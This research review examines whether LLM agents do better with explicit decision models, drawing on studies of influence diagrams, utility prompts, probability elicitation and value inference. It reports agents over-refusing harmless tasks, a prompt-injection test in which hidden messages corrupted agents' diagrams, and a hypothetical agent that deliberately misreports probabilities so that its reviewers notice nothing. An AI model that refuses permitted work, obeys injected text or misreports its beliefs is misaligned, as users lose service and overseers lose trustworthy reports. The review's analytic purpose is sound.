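The diagram made some agents less useful. On the harmless phone tasks, task completion fell by up to 14% for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although the paper's introduction reports no noticeable side effects. The agents lost points mostly by asking for permission to read text messages, even when the user had told them to look something up in one. Asking ended the task and counted as a failure, though a real user could have said yes. On AgentHarm, agents refused harmless tasks such as buying distilled water on the dark web. RedCode-Exec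 can't measure this problem because an agent that refused every case would get a perfect score.

Most of the gain on the phone tasks depended on revising the diagram. When the researchers kept the first version throughout, GPT-4o's refusal rate was only 37%, and it completed 49% of the harmless tasks instead of 60%. In one task, the user tells the agent to follow a suggestion Brian made in a text message, and the conversation is about planning a theft. The instruction doesn't mention theft, so the first diagram would not have included it. On the other two benchmarks, where the danger is usually visible from the start, revision made almost no difference.

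This is good evidence that a model drawn before a task begins can miss what matters later. It is weaker evidence for the diagram itself, because the revision prompt also made the language model inspect every new screen for risks. An agent that made the same inspections but kept its notes as a plain list might have done as well. Each action also cost about three times as much with the diagram, although on RedCode-Exec the smaller GPT-4o-mini could draw and revise the diagrams at half that cost with similar results.

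An attacker can also corrupt a decision model that an agent revises itself. Ten phone tasks hid malicious instructions in messages or posts. GPT-4o resisted the instructions in one task with the safety prompt and seven with the diagram, while Claude improved from seven to all ten. Gemini improved only from none to one, and Qwen stayed at three. Hahm and colleagues found that Gemini and Qwen had added incorrect nodes to the diagram in response to the hidden instructions. A server agent that updated its breach probability from the news would have the same weakness, since a fake security notice could make it install a faulty update.

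### A utility function in the prompt

Marom (2026), in *UtilityMax Prompting*, also leaves everything to the language model but tells it exactly what to maximise. The influence diagram behind the prompt has one decision node, which is the model's answer. The chance nodes are properties the answer might have, and the utility function combines them. The method works only if the expected utility can be split into parts that the language model can estimate separately. To recommend romantic comedies, for example, the model scores each film *a* as

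Score(*a*) = E[rating | *a*] × P(comedy | *a*) × P(romance | *a*)

where E[rating | *a*] is the rating it expects the user to give the film. The prompt tells it to propose some candidates, estimate the three quantities for each, multiply them and return the best. A film with an expected rating of 4.5, a 0.9 probability of being a comedy and a 0.3 probability of being a romance scores 1.2. One with 3.8, 0.9 and 0.8 scores 2.7, so it wins despite the lower rating.

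Marom tested the prompt on 20 users of MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. The language model saw a user's ratings of 100 films and recommended ten of the next 50 films that person had watched. A recommendation counted as correct if the film was both a comedy and a romance and the user had rated it 4 or 5. One comparison prompt said that the user was in the mood for comedy and romance films. A stricter one also told the model not to suggest anything outside these genres. The table gives the share of recommendations that were correct:

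| Language model | Plain prompt | Strict prompt | Utility function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The gain is about half a film in a list of ten. It appeared in all three models, and the differences were statistically significant on a related measure of how well the models ordered the films.

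But "comedy and romance films" can mean films of either kind, and the scoring accepted only films that were both. The formula removes this ambiguity by multiplying the two probabilities. A sentence asking for films that are both a comedy and a romance, and that the user would rate at least 4, would also have removed it, but Marom didn't test one. The formula also made the model assess each candidate separately, which may help by itself. The experiment shows that stating an objective precisely can improve the answer, but this may not require a utility function.

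The advice on writing objectives is useful either way. The designer multiplies the rest of the objective by a condition if failing it should rule out an answer, and adds the condition if it is only a preference. Each condition should describe something observable, such as "the user opens the app at least three times in the next week" rather than "the user is happy". For the payment server, "payments fail for more than ten minutes" is easier to estimate than "a serious outage".

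### Scores as an explanation

Some researchers value decision models mainly for the record they leave of how a decision was made. Jansen and Pehlke (2025), in *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes*, propose restricting language models to small tasks within established methods of analysis. In one such method, language models play the people affected by a decision. They suggest options and criteria, the system merges the suggestions, and the models weight the criteria and score each option. The system chooses the option with the highest weighted total.

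A reviewer can see from the scores which criterion settled the choice, and can change a weight to find out whether the result holds. But the reviewer can't see from them why a language model gave an option 4 points instead of 8, as Jansen and Pehlke acknowledge. They did not test whether people understood the records or could find mistakes in them, so their claim about explanation rests only on how the system works.

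They tested how often the process agreed with people by running 102 investment proposals through it and comparing the results with the votes of an online organisation whose members decide together how to spend its funds. The members had approved 70 of the proposals, so approving every proposal would have matched their votes in 70 cases. The process matched them in 75 cases when it used a small open model, OSS-20b, but in only 53 when it used GPT-5.

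Jansen and Pehlke also gave 10 penalty points for approving a proposal that the members had rejected and 1 for rejecting one they had approved. GPT-5 had the lowest total of the seven models, 76, which they take as a sign of more risk-aware decisions. But rejecting all 102 proposals would have totaled only 70. These results give little reason to think that the process judged the proposals well, although a readable record still helps a person correct a poor decision.

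### Separating the model from the extra reasoning

In all these experiments, the agent with a decision model also did more reasoning, read a longer prompt or both. The DeLLMa study came closest to controlling for this, since one of its comparison prompts asked for similar steps and o1-preview cost about as much to run. But DeLLMa also had the language model rank dozens of possible futures, which neither comparison did.

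Newer studies have suitable controls but haven't applied them to decision models. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) replaces a model's written reasoning with padding of the same length in the same position, then recalculates the probability of the model's decision. Any change in that probability must come from the content of the reasoning. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, researchers inserted the beginning of an agent's reasoning about one decision into another, then made the agent choose an action. The agent followed the inserted reasoning, so what an agent has written can influence what it does, at least in the simple grid worlds of that study.

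A researcher could run a similar test with the server tree by changing the breach probability from 0.01 to 0.04. The prompt length and the arithmetic stay the same, but the better action changes from postponing to installing. If the agent makes the same choice both times, it isn't using the tree's numbers, even if having a tree in the prompt improves its average results.

### Acting on a stated belief

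*Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* applies much the same idea, holding the evidence fixed and varying the costs. The researchers first asked a language model for a probability, such as the chance that a student would drop out. In a new conversation, they gave it the same evidence and the costs of the two possible mistakes, then asked for a probability and an action. Acting is best when the probability is at least the cost of acting unnecessarily divided by the sum of the two costs, as with Lumière's threshold for offering help. If unnecessary support costs 100 and missing a dropout costs 1,000, the school should offer support whenever the probability is above about 0.09.

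The test covered 200 cases from 20 datasets, with five pairs of costs and eight ways of describing them. The six models were small enough for a company to run on its own hardware. When they answered directly, a quarter to a half of their actions contradicted the probability stated in the same answer. Telling them to work through the calculation reduced this share to 5–8% for the three best models, but it was still 15–50% for the other three.

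Seeing the costs also shifted the probabilities that the models stated in direct answers, by about 0.16 to 0.24 after allowing for random variation. An agent that raises its estimate of the probability of a fault because an outage would be expensive counts the expense twice. This is a serious error for an agent like the server's, whose choice depends on whether that probability is above or below 0.025.

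Further training on correct examples reduced both faults. The models' beliefs became much steadier, and the better models misapplied the costs in fewer than 2% of cases when the wording was familiar and they wrote out the calculation. They did worse when a whole type of wording, such as bets or insurance, was missing from their training.

The researchers also removed one or both costs from half of the cases and replaced each with an irrelevant sentence of the same length, such as one stating how many minutes an intervention takes. A model should then name what is missing instead of choosing. When answering directly, the untrained models correctly identified which costs were present or missing in only 11–43% of cases. After training, five of the six did so in at least 93% of cases. A solver detects a missing cost automatically, because it can't calculate an expected cost without it, but it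 can't detect that a whole branch is missing.

Larger models are more consistent. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* cites earlier evaluations of leading models that found them to be fairly coherent decision-makers, though their behaviour could still diverge from their stated beliefs.

### What choices reveal about values

An agent that acts on its beliefs may still weigh the consequences differently from its owner. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) used models' choices to infer how the models weigh consequences. They tested four simplified medical problems: heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. For each patient, the model gave a probability of illness and, in a separate conversation, diagnosed the illness, ruled it out or deferred the decision.

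The researchers then looked for the relative costs that best explained each model's choices. Suppose a false alarm costs 1, a missed illness costs 5 and deferring costs 0.5. At a 0.2 probability of illness, the expected cost is 0.8 for diagnosing it and 1.0 for ruling it out, so deferring is best. A model that consistently diagnosed the illness at that probability would be acting as if deferring cost more than 0.8.

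They also asked the models directly which costs they used. The table gives the percentage of choices that were best according to each set of costs. In the last column, the decision prompt included the probability the model had given earlier.

| Language model | Costs the model stated | Costs fitted to its choices | Fitted costs, with its probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
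| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

Picking one of the three actions at random would match a third of the choices, so the values that GPT-5 with minimal reasoning stated predicted its choices worse than random guessing. An owner who fills in a decision model by asking an agent what it values may get numbers that don't reflect how it behaves.

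The fitted costs look much better, partly because the researchers chose them to match these same decisions. Some models also deferred almost every time on some problems, and costs that favor deferring will explain those choices well even if the model never weighed its options. The middle column is therefore only modest evidence that the models pursue consistent goals.

The last column is more encouraging for explicit models. Adding the models' own probability estimates to the prompts made their choices more consistent. It also made them less willing to defer, as if their values had changed along with the information. Yamin and colleagues found the same when they supplied the correct probabilities. If only the probabilities had improved, the models should have gained most where their own estimates were worst. But the gains predicted on that assumption had a weak negative correlation with the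 actual gains (−0.26). The correlation was 0.75 once the researchers allowed for the change in values.

### How well instructions change values

Yamin and colleagues then told the models which costs to use. The costs fitted to their choices usually moved in the right direction, but often by too little or too much. They moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning, which was the most likely to land near the target, and in 25% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. If an owner writes in a prompt that a breach is two and a half times as bad as an outage, the agent will probably become more careful about breaches. But its choices may imply a different ratio, whereas a solver would apply exactly 2.5.

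Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, found a similar pattern with attitudes to risk in six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Cautious or aggressive prompts considerably changed the models' scores on a standard 13-question test for investors, for example moving Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from average risk tolerance to low or high.

The researchers then had the models choose between pairs of lotteries and fitted many kinds of utility function to the choices. The best function for each model predicted between 60% and 94% of its choices, compared with 50% for a coin toss. No single utility function describes the choices of the models at the lower end well, so an owner couldn't write down those models' attitude to risk even after watching hundreds of decisions.

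They also tried to give the models a particular attitude to risk. Putting example choices in the prompt didn't help, even when there were 40 of them. Further training worked much better. In about 85–98% of new lotteries, models trained with the more successful of two methods chose the option that was best under the target utility function.

Models trained to take more risks with lotteries mostly became more willing to take risks with money, and changed less on questions about health, ethics or social life. They also rated risky situations as less dangerous, so training meant to change their values also changed their stated beliefs. The reverse happened in the medical problems, where adding a probability to the prompt changed the models' apparent values. A decision model keeps probabilities and values separate, so an owner can change one without changing the other.

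A model with ordinary values can also make a strange choice because it plans poorly. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates a model's values in multi-round games while allowing for mistakes in its decisions.

Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, measures how reliably a model picks the best option without asking it for beliefs or values. The probability of choosing option *i* is

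P(*i*) = exp(α × EU*ᵢ*) / Σ*ⱼ* exp(α × EU*ⱼ*)

where EU*ᵢ* is the option's expected utility. When α is 0, the choice is random, and as α grows, the model picks the best option more and more reliably. Helzner estimated α for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two tasks, deciding which insurance claims to investigate and betting on draws from urns. The tests varied the models' temperature, a setting that makes their output more random, and didn't vary the instructions.

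In the urn task, GPT-4o's α fell from about 110 at the lowest temperature to 52 at the highest. These values mean that if two options differ by 0.02 on a utility scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4o would choose the better one 90% of the time at the lowest temperature and 74% at the highest. Its α also fell in the insurance task. Claude's results showed no clear trend, but its insurance test could have missed an effect as large as GPT-4o's, so temperature may still have affected Claude.

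An agent could have a high α while reliably pursuing a goal its owner would reject, because its choices alone are little evidence of which beliefs and utilities lie behind them. But the result for GPT-4o suggests a practical advantage of using a solver. If the language model only supplies the inputs, temperature can still alter those numbers, but it can't make the solver pick the option they rank lower.

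### One decision at a time

In most of these tests, the experiment ends after the agent makes one decision. The researchers have already chosen the options (seven fruits, 50 films, or diagnosing, ruling out and deferring) and what counts as success. People making real decisions have to work out both for themselves, and they often forget important objectives. Causal Influence Prompting is the main exception because the language model decides what to include in its diagram, but the benchmark's designers still decided which dangers counted.

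The tests also provide almost no evidence about maintaining diagrams over time. In the experiments by Hahm and colleagues, an agent revises its diagram during a task, then uses a new one for the next task. They suggest reusing diagrams to save money but don't test what happens when an old diagram no longer fits. Many of the language models tested are also out of date. A stronger model may need less help from a diagram or may follow one more faithfully, so these gains could now be smaller or larger.

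A more useful test would give an agent a simulated server and a year of weekly updates. Researchers could publish an exploit in the tenth week, add automatic rollback in the twentieth and have the owner become more worried about breaches in the thirtieth. They could then compare three agents, one with the original tree, one with a written rule and one with only a careful prompt, by counting the wrong decisions each makes before it or its owner notices that something has changed.

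## Tests of language models as builders of decision models

Building a new decision model for each situation would keep an agent from relying on one that is out of date or doesn't fit. Wellman, Breese and Goldman (1992), in *From knowledge bases to decision models*, explained why a fixed model is too narrow for a program that must handle many kinds of case. Changing the model's inputs adapts it to similar cases, but not to cases with different options or causes. They therefore proposed storing general facts and having a program assemble the relevant ones into a decision model when needed. One such program, ALTERID, could store the fact that a bearing fault on a DC-10 airliner produces heavy smoke with probability 0.75, compared with 0.01 without the fault. It could then use such facts in a model for deciding whether to repair or replace a smoking engine.

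People still had to write every fact and probability in the store by hand. A language model has learned a great deal of general knowledge, so it might replace that store. It could draw a new tree for the payment server at 3 a.m. on a Sunday that accounts for nobody being on duty. The tree would need the right structure, probabilities and values, and researchers have mostly tested language models on these separately.

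### Variables, arrows and options

Published Bayesian networks are useful for testing structure because researchers know which arrows are correct. *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* (2026) used 26 of them to compare a language model with software that learns arrows from data. The language model found 60% of the true arrows, and the software, which had 10,000 samples for each network, found 80%. A combination of the two scored higher than the better of them on 22 networks, but the average gain was only 0.056 on a 0-to-1 score that also penalises false arrows. An owner without such data would have to use the language model alone, which scored 0.188 lower than the combination.

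Only 7% of the language model's false arrows were true arrows pointing the wrong way. Another 31% showed an indirect effect as a direct one, and 30% joined two variables that share a cause. This last kind of mistake could lead an agent to take useless actions. Suppose heavy traffic slows a server and makes updates fail. An agent whose diagram has an arrow from slowness to failed updates might spend money to speed up the server, but the updates would still fail.

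Shortcuts also appeared in *InsightFlow* (2026), which compared a language model's causal diagrams of 46 therapy sessions with those of two human annotators. The diagrams were similar in size, but the language model's averaged 1.06 triangles, compared with 0.40 and 0.14 for the annotators'. A triangle typically appears when somebody draws A → B → C and then adds A → C. The extra arrow is harmless if the probabilities are right, but it enlarges C's probability table and makes it easier to count A's effect twice. The two annotators agreed only modestly with each other, so there was no single correct diagram to compare with.

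A language model may also have read about the networks in these tests, so *KG-SoftMAP* (2026) withheld the names of the networks and their variables. The model got 54–62% of its proposed arrows right on two networks, and all of them right on Asia, a small textbook example about lung disease. The paper takes the errors as confirmation that the model was reasoning from meaning. But memorisation could also explain the perfect result on Asia, since that network is so well known.

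Results against experts are mixed too. In *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026), a language model did better than a simulated expert on three networks and worse on two.

Bayesian networks have no options or objectives, so these tests don't cover those parts of a decision model, which people often forget. *DecisionFlow* (2025) uses a language model to turn a written scenario into a decision structure, but it starts with a given list of actions. If asked about the server, a language model would probably suggest automatic rollback, which is common engineering practice. It is much less likely to have the information that rollback on this server erases customers' payments.

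### Probabilities

Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of the probabilities that language models supply, in *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*. They gave eight language models the structure of 80 published networks and descriptions of the variables, and asked for the probabilities in every table. Most of the models came closer to the published tables than a method that gave every state the same probability. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did worse than their non-reasoning counterparts. Changing the prompt didn't affect the overall results across the 80 networks, although it may have changed individual answers.

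Beating equal probabilities is a low standard. Equal probabilities would give the server's update a 0.5 chance of being faulty. If the true chance is 0.02, an estimate of 0.2 is much more accurate than 0.5, but it would still lead the agent to postpone an update it should install.

The estimates were more useful when Nafar and colleagues combined them with data. If a language model gives state *i* the probability *qᵢ* and the data contain *cᵢ* cases of it, the combined estimate is

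*pᵢ* = (α*qᵢ* + *cᵢ*) / (α + Σ*ⱼ* *cⱼ*)

where α is the number of real cases that the language model's opinion counts for. Suppose it puts the probability of a faulty update at 0.05, α is 10, and the vendor's last 40 updates were all sound. The estimate is (10 × 0.05 + 0) / (10 + 40) = 0.01, so the agent should install. The data alone would give zero, which nobody should believe after only 40 updates.

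GPT-4o's estimates combined with three samples came closer to the published probability tables than 30 samples did alone. Thirty samples are a weak baseline because they leave many rows of a table empty, but the estimates also beat equal starting probabilities combined with the same data. This is the strongest evidence for using language models to supply probabilities, and it supports using their estimates as a starting point that data can correct. Nafar and colleagues warn that beating an uninformed guess doesn't make the estimates fit for safety-critical use, and that the networks may have been in the models' training data.

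The order of questions can change a language model's probability estimates. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet how likely it was that a man or woman who had performed surgery was the doctor rather than the nurse. Claude gave a probability of 100% in all 210 sessions when it first estimated how many doctors and nurses perform surgery, but its median probability was 95% when it made those estimates last. Order also affected people's answers, but less.

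Both language models also estimated in 99–100% of trials that exactly 0% of nurses perform surgery. That is nearly true, but a zero is dangerous in a decision model because no later evidence can raise it. If a language model set the server's breach probability to zero, postponing would appear to carry no breach risk, however many attacks were under way. These are older language models, and newer ones may be less rigid.

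Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested whether language models follow basic rules of probability, such as that the probabilities of all possible results must add up to 1. When they asked for related probabilities in separate chats, almost every model broke each rule in more than half of the scenarios. When they asked within one chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke a rule in 10% of scenarios and Gemma 4 in one out of 30. Asking for everything in one chat therefore improves consistency, but it may not be the most accurate method, since Nafar and colleagues got more accurate tables from seven of their eight models by asking about each state separately.

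*Beyond Calibration* (2026) points out that checks of this kind are easy to run because they don't require knowing the right answers. For answers that Qwen3.8-27B wrote out, its measure of how far the probabilities of a statement and its opposite are from adding up to 1 was 0.122. An error of that size matters for the server, where the choice changes at a probability of 0.025. But passing the check doesn't show that the probabilities are accurate. A language model that gives a fault probability of 0.01 and a no-fault probability of 0.99 is consistent even if the true fault rate is 0.05.

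Language models calculate very well with probabilities that someone else supplies. Filbry and colleagues invented worlds of fictional proteins, gave language models all the relevant probabilities, and had them update their beliefs after each of six experiments. With reasoning turned on, the models' answers were almost exact. In a harder version that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported results of simulations it had never run, but it matched the correct answers once it could run code. Filbry and colleagues conclude that such models may no longer need rigid software to control how they update, but still recommend a written record of the current probabilities, so that the probabilities stay consistent between conversations and people can inspect them.

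### Values and weights

The same probability can justify different actions under different values, and *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* stresses that it cannot justify any action until somebody states those values. Two experiments from 2026 tested whether language models can supply the values. In one, the models stood in for the people whose values count, and in the other they had to find out what somebody else wanted.

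Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026), in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems...*, studied how language-model agents set weights for healthcare planning. Three agents based on a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, played an intake worker, a doctor and a scheduler at a clinic. They rated the importance of patients' waiting time, doctors' idle time and overtime from 1 to 9. The ratings were sensible at first. The agents rated overtime 1.7 to 3.0 points higher when the clinic's projected overtime rose, and each agent gave more weight to its own role's concern than the others did in all 12 combinations of role and clinic condition.

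The agents then exchanged scores. After three rounds, the expected difference between roles was clear in only three of the 12 combinations and had reversed in six. When the agents exchanged arguments as well, the difference was clear in only one. Moving the scores towards their average by formula necessarily kept all 12 differences, because it preserves the order of the scores. A designer who wants several points of view should therefore collect the ratings separately and average them in code.

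In a second experiment, larger versions of Qwen3.5 chose between plans for an emergency department that specified a waiting time and weekly opening hours for a minor injuries unit. Boresta and colleagues showed every pair of plans in both orders. The 9-billion-parameter version picked the same plan both times for only 19–26% of pairs, and the 27-billion version for 29–61%. The smaller version sometimes chose a plan that was worse on both measures, always when the better plan came second. The plans' waiting times and hours clearly helped to predict the choices in only two of the six combinations of language model and role. In the other four, the models may have done little more than pick the first option.

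To test whether uncertainty about the weights matters, the researchers compared the best plan under the average weights with a cautious plan, the one that does best under the least favourable weights in the plausible range. The plans differed in 10 of 16 cases at the clinic and 5 of 6 in the emergency department. In one case, the average-weight plan led to 50 minutes of total waiting and 6 minutes of overtime, while the cautious plan led to 23 minutes of waiting and 16 minutes of overtime.

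This is the strongest evidence against letting language models make up an organisation's weights, though the researchers tested small models and turned reasoning off in the second experiment. They had no human weights for comparison, so even the stable answers could have been wrong.

Agents did better at drawing out somebody else's values. In *Let's Have a Conversation*, Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026) had agents help choose start times for ten schools in San Francisco. Language models played 436 principals, parents and officials. Each had a hidden utility function that it was told not to reveal directly, and could check how well each proposed schedule satisfied it. The best agent found an ideal schedule for 65.1% of these simulated people through conversation, but for only 16.7% after a single exchange. Asking them to share everything at the start raised the single-exchange figure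 to just 26.3%. Like Phillips's clients, the simulated people often raised a concern only after seeing a proposal that ignored it.

How much freedom the agent had to change the mathematical model also mattered:

| Agent, based on GPT-4.1 | Ideal schedule found |
|---|---|
| General chatbot that writes its own code | 31.4% |
| Writes code, with a description of the problem | 50.2% |
| The same, with solutions in readable form | 54.8% |
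| Uses four fixed tools instead of writing code | 65.1% |

In one conversation, an agent that wrote code suggested leaving some schools without a start time. The simulated principal agreed, and the agent removed the requirement that a preschool have one. A real principal might also have missed the mistake. The fixed tools prevented it because they could change weights and limits but not the rule that every school needs a start time. With GPT-5, the fixed tools' lead over the general chatbot shrank but remained large (63.3% against 44.7%).

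All 3,488 conversations cost $800, or about 23 cents each, so the computing for a conversation is cheap. But real parents don't have a tool that scores each schedule against their preferences. In the main experiments, GPT-4.1 played both the agent and the person, which may have made the two unusually good at interpreting each other's messages.

### What becomes cheap

The Utrecht cancer team's best method yielded about 90 probabilities an hour from experts, so a thousand would take about 11 hours. A language model can write a thousand in minutes, but checking them at two minutes each would take a person 33 hours, three times as long as the experts would need to provide them.

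More computing power doesn't help much with the checking, because the evidence is often missing. The Utrecht team could check fewer than half of its probabilities against its patient records. The server's owner would have the same trouble. One faulty update out of 50 in a year is only 1.8 times as likely if the true fault rate is 0.02 as it is if the rate is 0.05, and the two rates call for opposite choices.

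Interviews with experts were slow partly because they included some checking. The expert had to think about each question and could object if it made no sense. When a language model fills in the tables, the expert may see only the finished diagram, and experiments with shortened fault trees suggest that people are bad at noticing what is missing from such a diagram.

The saved time is best spent on the few numbers that affect the choice. A language model could supply the rough estimates and ranges for a sensitivity analysis, and people could then check only the numbers that the analysis shows to matter. But when estimates are this quick to get, it is also easy to add 500 probabilities that nobody will look at.

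### Asking several language models

If one language model is unreliable, an obvious remedy is to average several. This works well only if their mistakes differ. For *n* estimates whose errors have the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ between each pair, the error of the average has the variance

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

Averaging the estimates of five language models reduces the typical error by 55% if their errors are independent. If the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.6, averaging five models reduces it by only 18%, and averaging a thousand reduces it by no more than 23%.

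There is some evidence both for mistakes that differ between language models and for mistakes they share. Nafar and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was overconfident and Gemini 1.5 Pro underconfident, and that different models did best on engineering, business and medicine. Averaging should help with such differences. But GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from different companies, both gave the same zero in nearly every trial. Language models learn from much of the same text, so they could all repeat a mistake that is common in it. For example, if most articles about a vendor's updates were written before it changed its testing, five models might agree on an outdated fault rate.

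Agreement between language models is therefore weak evidence that an estimate is right, just as agreement within the European Medicines Agency's team was weak evidence for its pandemic forecast. Disagreement is more informative, because at least one of the models must be wrong. An owner could ask five language models for each of the server's probabilities and have an engineer check those for which the estimates fall on both sides of the threshold where the choice changes.

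### When an agent writes its own decision model

In several of these systems, the same language model writes the decision model and then acts on it. In *DecisionFlow*, the language model builds the structure, infers the utilities and picks the action. In Marom's method, a person writes the utility function, but the language model estimates every quantity in it and chooses the answer.

This arrangement can still be useful because writing the numbers down stops them from changing between conversations and lets a solver apply them exactly. But it doesn't add any knowledge about the world. If the language model wrongly puts the chance of a vendor's update failing at zero, the tree will contain the same error, and the agent will install a faulty update that the calculation appears to justify.

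A solver could even make such an agent's decisions worse. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* used medical diagnosis tasks to test how well the probabilities that language models stated could predict patients' true conditions. Adding the action each model chose in a separate chat reduced the average prediction error by about 5–6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout, although the estimates for individual tasks varied widely. The actions therefore reflected information about the patients that the stated probabilities left out, and a solver that received only those probabilities would lose it.

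Consistent answers also would not prove that an agent was reporting honestly. The same researchers note that a sophisticated agent could pass their tests while deliberately misreporting its beliefs. For example, a server agent whose training favored finishing tasks quickly might write down a low fault probability whenever an installation was waiting. Its decision model would then recommend the action the agent was already inclined to take, and a reviewer who checked only the arithmetic would find nothing wrong.

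An outside check therefore has to use information that didn't come from the agent. For the server, fault counts should come from the vendor's record or the company's own logs, and the owner should supply the costs of an outage and a breach. An engineer who knows the server should look for missing options and effects, such as the erased payments. The agent also shouldn't be able to change the decision model just before using it. Fixed tools like those in the school experiment could let the agent enter a new update's details without letting it delete a branch or lower a cost.

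A second language model can do part of this work, such as looking for arithmetic errors or suggesting branches, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. The owner can test any checker by planting errors and counting how many it finds. For example, they could change the fault probability from 0.05 to 0.005 in some copies of the tree and remove the breach branch from others.

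## Arguments for and against applying this record to AI agents

Anyone who recommends decision models for AI agents because organisations benefited from them is relying on five claims:

1. Explicit models improved organisations' choices.
2. The improvement came from the models and not only from the conversations around them.
3. An agent will act on the model its owner gives it.
4. The agent's situations will stay within the model's scope.
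5. The gain will repay the cost of building and maintaining the model.

### Testing the five claims

Companies that used decision analysis almost never had a comparison group, and most of the evidence that it improved choices came from the analysts who did the work. The best counterargument comes from diagnosing faulty motorcycle engines, where a calculated order of tests beat mechanics' rules of thumb by 14%. Choosing the next test resembles an agent's work more than choosing a corporate strategy does.

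An agent's owner could also run the experiment that Macmillan ruled out for oil companies, by letting the tree decide half of the updates and a fixed rule the other half. But faults and breaches are rare and expensive, so the results would be noisy. If the true average cost is $2,000 for installing an update and $1,000 for postponing it, each half would need about 700 updates before the expected difference reached two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance. That would take 27 years at one update a week. Using a hundred servers wouldn't make the test a hundred times faster, because a faulty update may fail on all of them.

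Phillips's cases suggest that much of the benefit came from conversation. The managing director remembered his troubled launch when he saw a draft tree, and Robb Wilmot closed the computer once he knew what to do. The reply is that people needed a model to react to, since the manufacturer's board had already argued for 11 months without one. An owner and an engineer can also have the conversation once and let the agent reuse the result. But the agent won't have the new idea that a surprising case might have given them. This is the weakest step in applying the record to AI agents, since most of the record concerns people who learned something while building a model.

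Whether an agent acts on its decision model depends on how the agent is designed. Language models that read probabilities and costs in a prompt sometimes choose an option those numbers don't support, which a solver can't do. But the managers in the shampoo meeting overruled their decision model partly because of considerations it left out, which a solver would have ignored. What a decision model leaves out therefore matters more when the agent has less freedom to overrule it.

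People overlook options and objectives they care about, and conditions change after they finish a model. The best reply to this objection is to use models for narrow decisions, like Vista-II's or the choice about security updates. That doesn't help a general assistant that might both book travel and negotiate contracts.

Suppose the server tree takes 20 hours to build and 10 hours a year to maintain, at $200 an hour. If it improves the choice for one weekly update in twenty, saving $1,000 each time, it saves $2,600 a year and costs $2,000 to maintain. Recovering the $4,000 building cost takes almost seven years, so a simple rule would have done nearly as well. Across a hundred servers, the same tree saves $260,000 a year and recovers its building cost within a week.

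### Repetition and speed

Repetition also multiplies the losses from errors. If the true probability of a fault is 0.02, each wrong postponement loses $200, which adds up to about $1 million a year across a hundred servers.

It also links decisions that a tree treats separately. Suppose an update either works on all hundred servers or fails on all of them. Installing it everywhere at once has an expected cost of $200,000, and postponing it everywhere costs $100,000. If the agent installs it on one server first, and on the other 99 only if it works, the expected cost is about $7,000, ignoring the short delay. A tree for a single server doesn't include this option, however accurate its numbers are.

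An agent can respond within seconds, which is useful when somebody publishes an exploit at 3 a.m. But that speed removes the pause in which a person might object, so the agent's owner may first hear about a bad decision from customers.

### Objectives that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied what happens when a machine optimises an objective that includes only some of the attributes a person values. They proved that the person eventually ends up below any given level of utility, however low, if these conditions hold:

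- The person's utility rises with every attribute, and the machine's objective rises with every attribute it includes.
- Resources are limited, so the machine can't keep raising everything.
- The machine continues until its objective is as high as it can get.
- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every level of utility, the feasible states that are at least that good form a compact set, meaning one that is closed and bounded.
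- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

Suppose the server's owner cares about outages and erased payments, but tells the agent only to reduce the yearly cost of outages. The agent finds that it can restore service faster from older, simpler backups. Each step in that direction halves the cost of outages and doubles the cost of erased payments. If *x* is protection against outages and *y* is protection of payments, then

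U = −$40,000 × 2⁻ˣ − $5,000 × 2⁻ʸ, with *x* + *y* ≤ 0

and each step raises *x* by 1 and lowers *y* by 1.

| Steps | Outages | Erased payments | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $40,000 | $5,000 | $45,000 |
| 1 | $20,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| 2 | $10,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 |
| 3 | $5,000 | $40,000 | $45,000 |
| 5 | $1,250 | $160,000 | $161,250 |

The agent's own measure improves at every step, but from the third step on, the owner loses more each time.

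The last two conditions are essential. If erased payments could cost at most $20,000, the agent would have nothing left to trade away after two steps, and the owner would be $15,000 better off than at the start. If each extra dollar of erased payments always saved two dollars of outages, the owner would gain from every trade.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analyse two remedies. The first is to make the machine keep every attribute omitted from its objective at its starting level, so that any improvement in the objective is a real improvement. But somebody has to identify those attributes or find a way to limit the machine's effects in general. The second is for the person to revise the objective regularly so that it contains what matters most at the time. This guarantees improvement in small steps if the machine wastes nothing and doesn't change the world too quickly for the person to react.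 An owner who checked after each step in the example would stop the agent at $30,000, but would have no time to do this if the agent took five steps overnight.

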